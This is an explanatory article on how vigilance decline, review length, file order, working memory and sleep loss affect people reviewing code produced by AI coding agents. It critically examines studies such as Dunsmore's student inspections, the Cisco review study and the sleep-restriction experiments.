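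Supervising a coding agent is more like a pilot's job of watching automated equipment while doing other things than like the task of Mackworth's observers, who had only one thing to do and no machine to rely on. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. When people also had other tasks, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases.

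*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested how well people detect a failure that happens only once in a session, as it might with a reliable system. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored engine status in a flight simulation. Another did only the engine monitoring, and a third did a simple visual detection task. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

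More people in the three-task group noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The same was true of the simple visual task. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. The three-task group was also worse at spotting the automation's failure than at spotting engine malfunctions when they controlled the system themselves.

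The experiment is unusually relevant to agents because many operators have to catch a single unexpected failure. But with only one failure per session, it measured how many people noticed and can't show whether those who missed the failure had lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or a lapse. Competing work may matter as much as elapsed time. An operator who runs several agents or answers messages between checks is more like the participants with three tasks than those who only watched the engines.

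### How far the results carry over to code review

Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement arises mostly because experiments force people to keep watching something. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which people also detected less over time. Both tasks consist of watching, however, so the findings may not apply to code review, which consists of reading.

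Code reviewers control their own pace. The double jump in Mackworth's clock test was over in a moment, but a faulty line of code stays on the screen, so a reviewer who notices that their mind has wandered can go back. In a 1993 experiment, people performed better at a monitoring task when they controlled how fast the items came. But self-pacing helps only if people use it to slow down, and a tired reviewer who wants to finish may skim instead.

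Reviewers also have to understand the code, and the evidence on complicated tasks is mixed. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in detection, though they missed many signals throughout. In a more recent comparison of two simulated tasks with 68 students, Darr found that complexity may reduce both the number of hits and their decline over time. Someone reviewing a difficult pull request could similarly miss many defects in the first ten minutes and about as many in the last ten. A shorter session would then do little to improve the review.

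Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that detection declined over time in tasks that needed deliberate effort, but not in tasks that people had practised until they were automatic. An experienced reviewer may spot a missing null check (a test for an absent value) almost automatically. Working out whether two parts of a program can interfere with each other takes deliberate effort every time, so it may be more vulnerable to a long session.

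Laboratory observers know what their target looks like, but code reviewers are looking for defects that can take almost any form. This variety may keep reviewers engaged, and one experiment found that observers performed better when targets varied more in appearance. It also makes review harder from the start, because reviewers can't scan for a fault they haven't thought of. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when they don't know where one will appear, and reviewers rarely know which file contains the defect.

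The results on rare targets transfer more easily to code review, because they don't depend on speed or on a monotonous display. If most changes are sound, reviewers will probably want more evidence before objecting. It is less clear how rare defects are in agent code, since paddo's second AI model found serious bugs in many changes that Claude had passed. But reviewers base their expectations on the defects they know about. If they miss most defects and nobody tells them, the agent will seem more reliable than it is.

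Reviewers also have to remember a lot, such as what the prompt asked for and how other files use the code. Parasuraman's experiments linked memory load to a loss of sensitivity only when events came fast. In a 1977 analysis of earlier studies, Parasuraman and Davies had put the threshold at one event at least every 2.5 seconds. A careful reader going through 300 lines an hour covers one line every 12 seconds, and would reach the threshold only above 1,400 lines an hour. The comparison is rough because lines are not separate events in the way that tones are, but it suggests that memory load is a greater risk for reviewers who skim than for those who read carefully.

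The laboratory evidence is least useful for judging the effect of session length. Most experiments lasted between ten minutes and two hours, and the decline in detection usually levelled off within 35 minutes. If code review followed the same curve, most of the decline in a reviewer's accuracy would come in the first half hour, and the sixth hour would be little worse than the second. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better argument against uninterrupted checking of any length than against long sessions. An argument against six-hour sessions has to rest on something that keeps building up, such as general tiredness or lost sleep.

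Watching an agent while it works is much closer to what the experiments measured. The operator doesn't control the pace, most of what scrolls past is fine, and a mistake may be a single command that deletes the wrong files. Sharpe and colleagues consider passive oversight of AI about the worst possible match for human attention, and expect people to disengage further as the systems become more reliable. They base this on research into other kinds of monitoring and have little direct evidence from people overseeing AI.

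Many agent sessions involve little passive watching. A typical turn in Claude Code takes under a minute, and then the operator judges the result and writes a new prompt. These frequent changes of activity resemble the interruptions that restored detection in Mackworth's experiments. The laboratory results apply best when an agent works for 20 minutes or more at a stretch, seldom makes a mistake, and has a supervisor who is expected to stop it in time while doing other work.

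## Where the 60-minute limit on code review comes from

In laboratory monitoring tasks, most of the decline in detection happens within about 35 minutes. Code review guides usually set a later limit. SmartBear, which sells review software, tells developers in *Best Practices for Code Review* not to review for more than 60 minutes at a time. Perforce, another toolmaker, gives the same limit in *Peer Code Review Best Practices*. An older SmartBear white paper, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, allows up to 90 minutes, on the grounds that after about an hour reviewers "simply wear out and stop finding additional defects".

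If the 60-minute limit were well established, it would be the most direct evidence available that long sessions harm review. The advice rests mainly on two studies, an experiment with students in Glasgow and a study of developers at Cisco. Jason Cohen publicised both, reporting the Cisco study in his 2006 book for SmartBear and drawing on the student experiment in his chapter of Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010). Neither study measured how tired the participants were.

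### The student experiment

Under the heading "Focus Fatigue", Cohen plots the average number of defects reviewers had found against the time they had spent. For the first hour, they found about one defect every ten minutes. The curve flattens around the 60-minute mark, and Cohen concludes in the caption that reviewers' ability to find defects "drops off precipitously" after 60 to 90 minutes.

O'Reilly's bibliography for the chapter lists the source as a conference paper by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*. The paper is about object-oriented code, which divides a program into many small units that call one another. It argues that some defects in such code are hard to find because the information needed to recognise them is scattered across the program. Its abstract doesn't mention time limits or tiredness.

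The full account of the experiment is in Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002). The participants were 41 third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde. They had spent weeks building a library system in Java, but had first inspected code only the previous week, in a practice session. For the experiment, they received a printout of about 200 new lines of code that let borrowers reserve videos. There were two versions of the code, each with ten defects. Dunsmore had planted some of these, and others were mistakes the lecturer had made when writing the code.

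The students worked alone under exam conditions, without a checklist, for up to two hours. They wrote down the time whenever they found a defect. The 18 students with one version found an average of 6.28 defects in 77 minutes, and the 23 with the other version found an average of 6.65 in 80 minutes. After the first hour, the average student found only 0.5 more defects.

### Why the curve flattens

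Tiredness could produce such a curve, but so could having few defects left to find. Every student missed the same one of the ten defects, a subtle fault in code that deleted items from a list while stepping through it. That left nine that students could realistically find, and the average student had found about six by the end of the first hour.

The remaining three were also harder than average. In one version, every student found two of the defects, but only a third noticed that a call to another part of the program was in the wrong place. Most of the defects found by half the students or fewer required information from outside the 200 lines, so a student who did not look it up would have missed them at any point in the review.

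A simple calculation shows how much of the slowdown this could explain. Suppose that nobody tires and that each of the nine defects is equally likely to catch a student's eye in any given minute. A student who finds six in the first hour has three left. The average student worked for roughly another 18 minutes, in which the expected number of finds is

3 × [1 − (1/3)^(18/60)] ≈ 0.8

At the first hour's pace, the student would have found 1.8 defects. But fewer defects were left to find, which lowers the expected number to 0.8 even without fatigue and accounts for most of the gap between 1.8 and the 0.5 that Dunsmore recorded. The true expectation without fatigue would be lower than 0.8, because the remaining defects were harder to find than the earlier ones.

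This model predicts a gradual slowdown, whereas Cohen describes a straight line and then a sudden drop. The students' reading habits could explain the sharper bend. Dunsmore concluded from the recorded times that most students read the code in the order it came. They would reach new defects at a fairly steady rate until the end of the code, and then reread lines they had already checked. If a first reading of 200 lines takes about an hour, the curve will bend at about that time, and with 400 lines it might bend at two hours.

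The later part of the curve also includes students who had already finished, whose defect totals could no longer grow. The nine students who found the most defects, eight or nine each, finished after 71 minutes on average, while the seven who found the fewest, two to four each, took an average of 89 minutes. So the students still searching later on were increasingly the weaker reviewers.

The steady first hour is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. If the students' detection had declined as Mackworth's observers' did, the curve should have begun to bend within the first half hour. Reading code may hold attention better than watching a clock, or the students' growing familiarity with the code may have offset a decline. Dunsmore did not count false alarms in this experiment either, so it cannot show whether sensitivity or the response criterion changed.

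A later experiment in the thesis partly tests the fatigue explanation. Dunsmore gave 69 students up to 90 minutes to find 14 defects in about 200 lines of code. One third used a checklist of common faults, another third wrote a summary of what each piece of code did, and the rest traced how the code would handle particular tasks, such as cancelling a booking.

The checklist group's rate of finding defects fell sharply after 60 minutes. The group that wrote summaries levelled off only towards the end, and the group that traced tasks was still finding defects at a similar rate when time ran out. If people could concentrate on code for only an hour, all three groups should have slowed at about the same point. Dunsmore suggests that the checklist group slowed because its members were more likely to have finished. On average, they found 7.3 defects in 72 minutes, while those who traced tasks found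 5.7 in 82 minutes. Tracing tasks may also have kept people more alert by giving them more varied work, so the comparison does not rule out fatigue.

If the students had stopped after one reading, they would have missed some defects. In the first experiment, five of the six students who found the misplaced call did so much later than expected from its position in the code, probably because they first had to understand code that came after it. In another of Dunsmore's experiments, students recorded when they started reading each part of the code. Among those working without a set method, 54% found most of their defects on the first reading, but between a fifth and a third found most on later readings.

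Unlike these students, operators of coding agents keep receiving new code to review. Each change brings new easy defects, so an operator should not find defects more slowly merely because the easy ones have run out. If an operator found fewer defects in the third hour, with changes of similar quality, fatigue would be a more likely explanation than it was in Glasgow. The students also had not spent hours prompting before their inspection, so their results cannot show how an operator performs at the end of a long session.

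### The Cisco study

The other support for the one-hour limit comes from working developers. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises ten months of reviews at Cisco, ending in May 2006. Fifty developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's conferencing software, before it was added to the project. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear's review software recorded the size and duration of each review, and SmartBear analysed the results.

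The analysts measured success by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density was much lower in reviews of more than 200 lines, so they recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, with 400 as the maximum. Density also fell when people read quickly. They set 400 to 500 lines an hour as the fastest acceptable speed and concluded that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

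The article then combines the limits of 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour, and concludes that reviewers should stop after one hour. But dividing the largest acceptable change by the fastest acceptable speed gives the *shortest* time in which someone can properly review that change. A person who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour takes two hours and stays within both limits. To calculate a maximum time, the analysts would have needed a minimum acceptable speed, which they had no reason to set.

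The article adds that many other studies support the one-hour limit, without naming any, and cites this agreement as a sign that the whole study is credible. The fuller account in Cohen's book also states that detection rates plummet after 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's close reading of it. A measured fall would be better evidence than the calculation. But nobody at Cisco assigned review lengths at random, so the long reviews may have involved different code or less experienced reviewers. Here too, reviewers would have found the easiest defects first.

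### Change size and reading speed at Cisco

The findings on size and speed are more useful than the time limit, but they also have weaknesses. The developers' defect records were unreliable, so the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted a defect each time the code was changed in a way that would not have happened without the review. By this measure, 61% of the reviews found no defects.

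Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low defect density can mean either that reviewers missed a lot or that there was little to find. The study's overall figures imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, so some changes must have been very large. Developers often produce changes of that size by moving files or renaming something throughout a program, and these tend to have few defects per line however carefully people read them.

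SmartBear interpreted low defect density differently in another part of the study. In about 15% of reviews, code authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. SmartBear concluded that the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, and said it had checked a sample of the discussions and found reviewers thinking for themselves. That explanation may be right, and if it is, low density does not by itself indicate poor reviewing.

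There is also an arithmetical link between speed and density:

defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × (defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour)

The study reported that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate and advised teams to expect about 15 an hour. At that rate, doubling the reading speed from 300 to 600 lines an hour halves the density of defects found, from 50 to 25 per thousand lines, even though the number found per hour stays the same.

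The faster reader may have missed half the defects, which is how SmartBear interprets the pattern. Or people may read faster when the code is simple and has fewer defects. Defects also slow a review, because the reviewer has to stop and describe each one. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same defects in the same code and assigning people different reading speeds.

The Cisco data also cannot support SmartBear's claim that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should reveal 70–90% of the defects, because the total number of defects is unknown. The figures have still become standard advice. RhodeCode's *Code Review*, the documentation for another review tool, recommends reading 100 to 300 lines in 30 to 60 minutes.

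### Studies of longer reviews

NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* recommends a longer limit of two hours for inspection meetings, in which a team goes through a document or piece of code that its members have already studied alone.

Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested this limit against NASA's records. Of 680 inspections with usable figures, 36 lasted more than two hours. These longer inspections found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 for the others. They also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour of staff time.

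Some meetings may have run long because there were so many defects to discuss, so the result doesn't show that long meetings make people better at finding them. The records also included inspections of requirements and designs as well as code, and some of the long meetings may have been several short ones that a team logged together. Shull and Seaman had already removed anything over four hours for that reason. But the figures do show why a falling rate of discovery is a poor reason to stop. Reviewers can find fewer defects in the second hour than in the first and still catch serious ones that nobody would otherwise have found.

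Other large studies of inspection examined different factors. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) summarises an industrial experiment that varied team size and the number and order of inspection sessions. None of these changes had a significant effect on the detection rate, and much of the variation between inspections remained unexplained. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) examined how fast people read, rather than how long they had been reading, in two sets of programs (371 and 246), with statistical controls for other influences.

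No published study appears to have assigned people to review code for different lengths of time and compared how well they did. Such an experiment would need a new piece of code for each hour, with planted defects of similar difficulty. It would also have to vary the order in which people received the pieces. Otherwise, poor results in the third hour might only mean that the third piece was harder. A second group could take a break between pieces. If that group found more defects in the later hours, that would be good evidence that continuous reviewing had tired the others.

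### Reading time for agent-written code

Older advice on formal code inspection recommends slower reading than the Cisco study does. Michael Fagan, who described the method in *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), later suggested reading at most 125 statements an hour, not counting comments. Edward Weller, whose article *Lessons from three years of inspection data* (1993) describes inspections of an operating system at the computer maker Bull HN, advised no more than 200 lines an hour. Tom Gilb and Dorothy Graham, who wrote a 1993 textbook, recommended at most one and a half pages an hour, or about 90 lines.

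Dunsmore compared these recommendations when planning the student experiment and found no clear consensus on the right speed, but general agreement that inspecting too much code makes inspection less effective. The students took 77 to 80 minutes to inspect 200 lines, about 150 lines an hour, which is close to Fagan's limit.

Suppose a developer's agents produce 3,000 lines of new code in a day. The table shows how long one person would need to read all of them, or a single 400-line change, at each recommended maximum speed. The table treats a statement as a line, although the two are not quite the same.

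| Source of the limit | Lines an hour | 3,000 lines | One 400-line change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilb and Graham | 90 | 33 hours | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Fagan | 125 | 24 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Weller | 200 | 15 hours | 2 hours |
| Cisco study | 400 | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |

The reading fits into a working day only at the Cisco study's speed, and even then it leaves time for little else. At Weller's speed, the work would occupy two people full-time. At the three older speeds, a 400-line change takes longer than the recommended hour, so a reviewer who follows both rules has to split it across several sittings or ask for a smaller change.

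Formal inspection takes even more time, because a whole team prepares and then meets. The University of Washington course slide *Inspection rate* estimates that inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours. At that rate, 3,000 lines would take 240 person-hours, or a full working day for 30 people. Few teams would spend that much time on a day's output from one developer's agents.

Some lines need less care than others, so a reviewer can skim a long list of test data and use the time saved on the code that handles payments. Agents may also write in a more uniform style than people do, which could make their code quicker to read. But Dunsmore's students already knew the system they were checking, while a reviewer of agent code may be the first person to work out how it fits together. The recommended speeds date from before coding agents, so they give only a rough idea of the time required.

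Even if the developer sets aside two hours a day for review, they would have to read 1,500 lines an hour to cover all 3,000. That is well above the speed at which the Cisco analysts doubted that reviewers were actually looking at the code.

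## File order and reviewer workload

Researchers have also compared what people catch early and late in a single review. A pull request usually changes several files, and GitHub and most other review tools list them alphabetically. If attention fades as a review goes on, reviewers should miss more of the defects in files near the bottom of the list.

### Detection in the first and last file

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested this in two ways. They first collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub; 26,685 of these pull requests had at least one review comment from a person. In pull requests with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments and the last files the fewest.

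The link between a file's position and the comments it received remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained tests, which reviewers comment on less. They also counted only the opening comment of each discussion. Based on the coefficients of their statistical model, the last of five files had about 24% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first. For comments on the first version of the code alone, the odds were about 16% lower.

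A reviewer who sees the same problem in several files may comment on it only in the first, which would produce a similar pattern. The researchers read 100 pull requests and found such comments in eight, so this can explain only a small part of the pattern. The larger difficulty is that the number of comments doesn't measure how many defects reviewers caught, since a comment may concern style or naming.

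The second part of the study was an online experiment with 106 participants, 72 of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of five Java files, of 44 to 63 lines each, without knowing that it contained two planted defects. One was a corner case, a mistake at the edge of a range. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 received a 10% discount, but the code gave no discount at level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, so the program added the default shipping charge to the UK charge.

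About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the corner case in the first file and the missing break in the last. The others saw them in the opposite order. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders looked alphabetical.

| Defect | Found when in first file | Found when in last file | Chi-square | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6.45 | 0.011 |
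| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.88 | 0.346 |

If position made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the corner case would occur by chance in about one in 90 such experiments. The gap for the missing break could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, a 64% drop in the odds of finding the corner case in the last file, is correct for odds, but the detection rate fell by 41%.

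Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the corner case because that bug takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that the two don't match. A missing break is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it was used to checking for it in every block of code where it could occur. This explanation fits Fisk and Schneider's distinction between deliberate and well-practised tasks. However, the experiment is too small to establish that position affects the two bugs differently. The missing-break results are compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one for the corner case.

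Most participants thought position had made no difference to them (72.6% for the corner case and 76.4% for the missing break). The researchers conclude that developers misjudge what affects their reviews. But the detection rate for the corner case differed by only 25 percentage points, so position may have decided the outcome for as few as one participant in four, and the other three would be right that it made no difference. A developer who has seen the files in only one order cannot know which group they are in.

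### File position outside the laboratory

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects in five programming languages to see what happened to code after review. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "crash" in the developer's description. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

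This adds little evidence that position causes missed defects. Files with a missed bug had an average position of 8.95, only slightly later than the 8.58 average for other files. The definition of a missed bug also covers more than half of all files, so it probably includes a lot of routine maintenance. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and those with more than 20 files had a missed-bug rate above 59% overall, so some of the rise may come from the size of the change. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for file complexity.

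Their results on comments are more informative. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. For pull requests of around ten files, this is close to the drop expected if reviewers left the same number of comments regardless of the size of the change. A file that received review comments is not necessarily safe, since files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, probably because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs.

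Rahman and colleagues also cite *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) as evidence that reviewers concentrate on early files in closed-source company projects too.

For *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the same team asked 1,355 developers about file order. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, although 42.4% followed it. The rest used approaches such as starting with the most important files or reading related files together.

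The paper reports that 63.9% of surveyed developers were concerned or uncertain about whether file order affected their ability to find bugs. Nearly all of them answered "maybe", and only about 8% gave a definite yes. The combined figure therefore overstates how convinced developers were that order matters.

The survey also reports its figure on fatigue inconsistently. The abstract says 57.6% of developers reported that alphabetical order increases context switching and contributes to fatigue, but in the results section 57.6% is the share who review files in some other order. The researchers also sorted 1,076 written explanations by theme, and only 101 were about fatigue or uneven attention. One reviewer wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired". Such accounts show that some people feel tired within a single review, but not that tiredness makes them miss defects.

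### Tiredness, reading order or a decision to stop

General tiredness probably doesn't explain the corner-case result. The change was only about 250 lines, and file order was random, so people who arrived tired should have been spread across both groups. Fregnan and colleagues suggest instead that people may pay less attention to items later in a sequence, or that the earlier files may use up their working memory, the short-term store people rely on while thinking.

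Participants also spent less time on the last file. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, although the two files with defects were almost the same length. A reviewer who spends 29% less time on a file is likely to find fewer defects in it, even if fully alert. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time on the first file working out what the change was for.

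Participants may have spent less time on the last file because they felt they had done enough. Finding one defect does not seem to have satisfied them, because those who found the defect in the first file found the one in the last more often (26 of 60, or 43%) than those who had missed the first (16 of 46, or 35%). They may still have had a rough idea of how long a review should take and hurried as they approached it.

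A file's place in the list also only loosely indicates when someone reads it. Bacchelli (2022), one of the researchers behind the experiment, cites earlier work in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews and moved to the next file in the list in almost 40% of their moves. *Breaking the Alphabet* cites another study of more than 23,000 pull requests, in which comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6% of them. If some participants in the experiment read the file listed last early, the effect of reading a file last could be larger than the table shows.

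In long agent sessions, it matters whether reviewers hurry through the last file because they are tired or because they feel the review has gone on long enough. Tired reviewers will also be less careful with the next pull request, while the others may start it with full attention. Telling the two causes apart requires a study in which people complete several reviews in a row.

### Working memory and a second large review

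In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had fifty people, most of them professional developers, review one small code change and then two large ones, which took a median of 84 minutes in total. Half of them reviewed the large changes in one order and half in the reverse order, so differences in difficulty between the two should largely cancel out.

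| Average per person | First large review | Second large review |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 30.0 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| Defects found | 3.68 | 2.98 |
| Defects found that needed several parts of the code | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Reviewers spent 31% less time on the second large review and found 19% fewer defects. Dividing average defects by average time gives about 7.4 defects an hour in the first review and 8.6 in the second. Their ability does not seem to have dropped sharply, although shorter reviews tend to have higher hourly rates anyway.

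Either fatigue or lower motivation could explain the drop. Sixteen developers from one company took part one at a time in a quiet room, while everyone else took part online. The company group's review time fell less between the two large reviews, which Baum and colleagues interpreted as a sign of less fatigue and more motivation. In a separate comparison, reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes than in the small one. The researchers could not tell whether the large changes had overloaded reviewers or the reviewers had chosen to put in too little effort.

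Before starting, participants reported how many hours they had already worked that day and how fit they felt. Neither answer was closely related to how many defects they found, with a correlation of −0.08 in both cases. This is one of the few direct checks on whether earlier work makes people worse at code review, but it is a weak one, because participants chose when to take part and an exhausted developer could have waited for another day. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews, and they may have included the most tired.

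The study's main question was whether people with more working memory find more defects. Forty-five participants took a test of remembering letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores found more delocalized defects (correlation 0.24), which are hard to spot without combining information from several parts of the code. The correlation was −0.01 for defects that a reviewer could see in one place.

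Memory might matter for finding delocalized defects, such as the one in the small change. One part of the program moved a column from one position to another, and a second part passed it the two positions in the wrong order. Each part looked fine by itself, so a reviewer had to remember the first while reading the second. Dunsmore's students had similar trouble with defects that depended on code outside the lines they were inspecting.

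Even for delocalized defects, working memory was only one of several influences, and time spent reviewing mattered more. A high working memory score seemed to make finding these defects possible but not certain. The researchers also compared showing related pieces of code together with scattering them, but the results were inconclusive.

These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that anyone's working memory shrinks during a session. People found about as many delocalized defects in the second large review as in the first, but they should have found fewer if tiredness had reduced their working memory. The whole decline was in the other defects. This is weak evidence, because the average was less than one delocalized defect per person, but it fits hurried reading better than reduced working memory.

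### Reviewers with many past reviews

Workload can also build up over months or years. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. They used a case-control design, starting from known outcomes and looking back for differences that might explain them.

The researchers searched review comments for security terms and checked the results by hand, which gave 516 reviews that had caught a security defect. They then traced known security defects back to the changes that introduced them and found 374 reviews that had missed one. These numbers can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the researchers selected reviews by their outcome.

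They compared the reviews on 18 characteristics, including how many reviews the reviewer had previously done on the project. Each additional past review was associated with about 1% lower odds of catching the defect, a substantial difference for someone with several hundred. Only the number of directories that a change touched better distinguished the reviews that caught the defect from those that missed it.

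Paul and colleagues had expected experience to help. They offer three possible explanations for the result. People who do many reviews may become less cautious, which the researchers call review fatigue, or they may have less time for each review. It may also be that reviewing ordinary code does not teach the skills needed to find security defects. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, but they recommend balancing review loads to avoid fatigue.

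That may be good advice, but a career total is a poor measure of fatigue. Someone with 800 reviews over six years may have done only one that day, while a newcomer with 40 may have done them all that week. The total also never falls when someone rests. It is a better measure of habituation, but it also reflects seniority and the kind of code people review.

The kind of code could matter a great deal. Reviewers caught all 53 defects that involved functions known to be dangerous, which they could recognise from a few lines, but missed 72 of the 81 defects in which a program failed to check its input properly. The statistical model did not include the type of defect, so if experienced reviewers handled more of the changes with hard-to-see defects, they would appear to be worse even if they were better.

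Other results also make a simple fatigue explanation less likely. Reviewers were *more* likely to catch a security defect in a file if they had done a larger share of its past reviews, or if they had more often reviewed the same author's work. Past reviewing apparently helps when it makes someone familiar with the code or the author.

The Chromium OS records show when each review took place, so researchers could run a better test by counting how many reviews each person had completed earlier that day or week. If fatigue caused the misses, they should increase with the day's count and fall after a day off. The career total should still predict misses among people who had done equally few reviews that day if the cause were habituation or the choice of reviewer.

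## Sleep loss and programming errors

A reviewer who is tired after a day of reviewing can recover overnight by sleeping well. Several of the developers who described long agent sessions did not sleep well, because they worked until the early hours or lay awake afterwards. They may already be impaired when they start reviewing the next morning, even if few changes are waiting.

### One night without sleep

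Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, asked 45 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy to write a small program at nine in the morning. Of these, 23 had agreed to stay awake the night before, and the other 22 slept as usual, for 6.5 hours on average. The students chose their own group because the researchers could not ethically order anyone to go without sleep. This made the study a quasi-experiment, so some other difference between the groups might explain the results, although the two groups had similar grades and had done similarly well on an earlier assignment.

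Nobody watched the students overnight, so the researchers relied on the students' own reports and on the psychomotor vigilance task to check that they had stayed awake. In this ten-minute test, a person presses a key whenever a symbol appears on a blank screen, and failing to respond within about half a second counts as a lapse. Each student in the sleepless group took the test once when rested and again on the morning of the experiment. If any of the test's five scores had improved, the researchers assumed that the student might have slept. They excluded eight students from the main analysis for this reason, leaving 15.

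The rule could have exaggerated the harm, since a person who copes unusually well with a sleepless night might also improve on one of the scores. But the results barely changed when the researchers put the eight students back.

The program had to translate English into Pig Latin, a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". The students had 90 minutes and were supposed to use test-first development, which means writing a test that fails and then the code that makes it pass. The researchers ran 13 automated checks that the students had not seen and measured quality as the share each program passed.

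| Average per student | Slept normally | No sleep (15) | No sleep (all 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 28.6% | 14.4% | 15.1% |
| Development activities completed | 7.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Share of activities done test-first | 45% | 25% | 25% |

Quality fell by 50%, from about 3.7 checks passed to 1.9. Of the three outcomes the researchers tested, only quality differed significantly after they corrected for multiple tests. The share of failed checks rose from 71% to 86%, an increase of about a fifth, so the researchers are mistaken when they describe the sleepless students' code as about 50% more likely to fall short of the specification.

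Part of the fall may be due to students who did very little. Six people in the sleepless group completed no development activity that the monitoring software recognised, compared with one in the rested group. The students also knew the study was about sleep, so some may have expected to do badly. The task was hard even for rested students, none of whom passed more than seven checks.

The sleepless students reported being awake for 16 to 28 hours, with a median of 18. If those figures are right, about half of them had slept during the day before their sleepless night, last waking at three in the afternoon or later. Students who had been awake longer tended to score lower (correlation −0.38), but the group was too small to rule out chance.

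The participants were novices with an average of half a year's professional experience, and most rated themselves inexperienced at test-first development. They were also writing code, the task an operator hands over to a coding agent, so the experiment did not test whether a tired person can judge existing code. The nearest evidence is in comments that three students made afterwards. One had trouble "reading and understanding properly", and another began to doubt pieces of code that would normally have been clear. Such doubts could lead a reviewer to raise more false alarms as well as miss defects.

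### Several short nights

Developers who work late with agents may go to bed at two and get up at seven for a week without missing a whole night of sleep. Sleep researchers call this sleep restriction, and Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022), in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, describe it as the most common form of sleep loss in everyday life. Before coding agents existed, 29.9% of working adults in America already averaged less than six hours a night, according to figures cited by Pilcher and Morris (2020) in *Sleep and Organizational Behavior*.

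Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on sleep restriction in 2003. They randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, under constant observation in a laboratory. In a companion experiment, people stayed awake for three nights in a row. The two experiments had 48 participants in total.

With four or six hours in bed a night, performance on every test got worse over the two weeks, and more so with four hours. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group ended up with about as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights, and only on lapses and a test of matching symbols to digits. On mental arithmetic, that group reached only the one-night level. Popular accounts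 often merge the two groups' results by claiming that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

The researchers found that lapses grew almost in a straight line with the total time a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. The excess can be calculated as

excess hours awake = days × (24 − hours slept − 15.84)

Someone who sleeps six hours a night builds up 2.16 excess waking hours a day, or about 15 in a week and 30 in two weeks. At four hours a night, the two-week total is about 58.

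*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reports an experiment in which 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses of attention in the three-hour group increased steadily over the seven days, whereas the vigilance decrement levels off early in a session.

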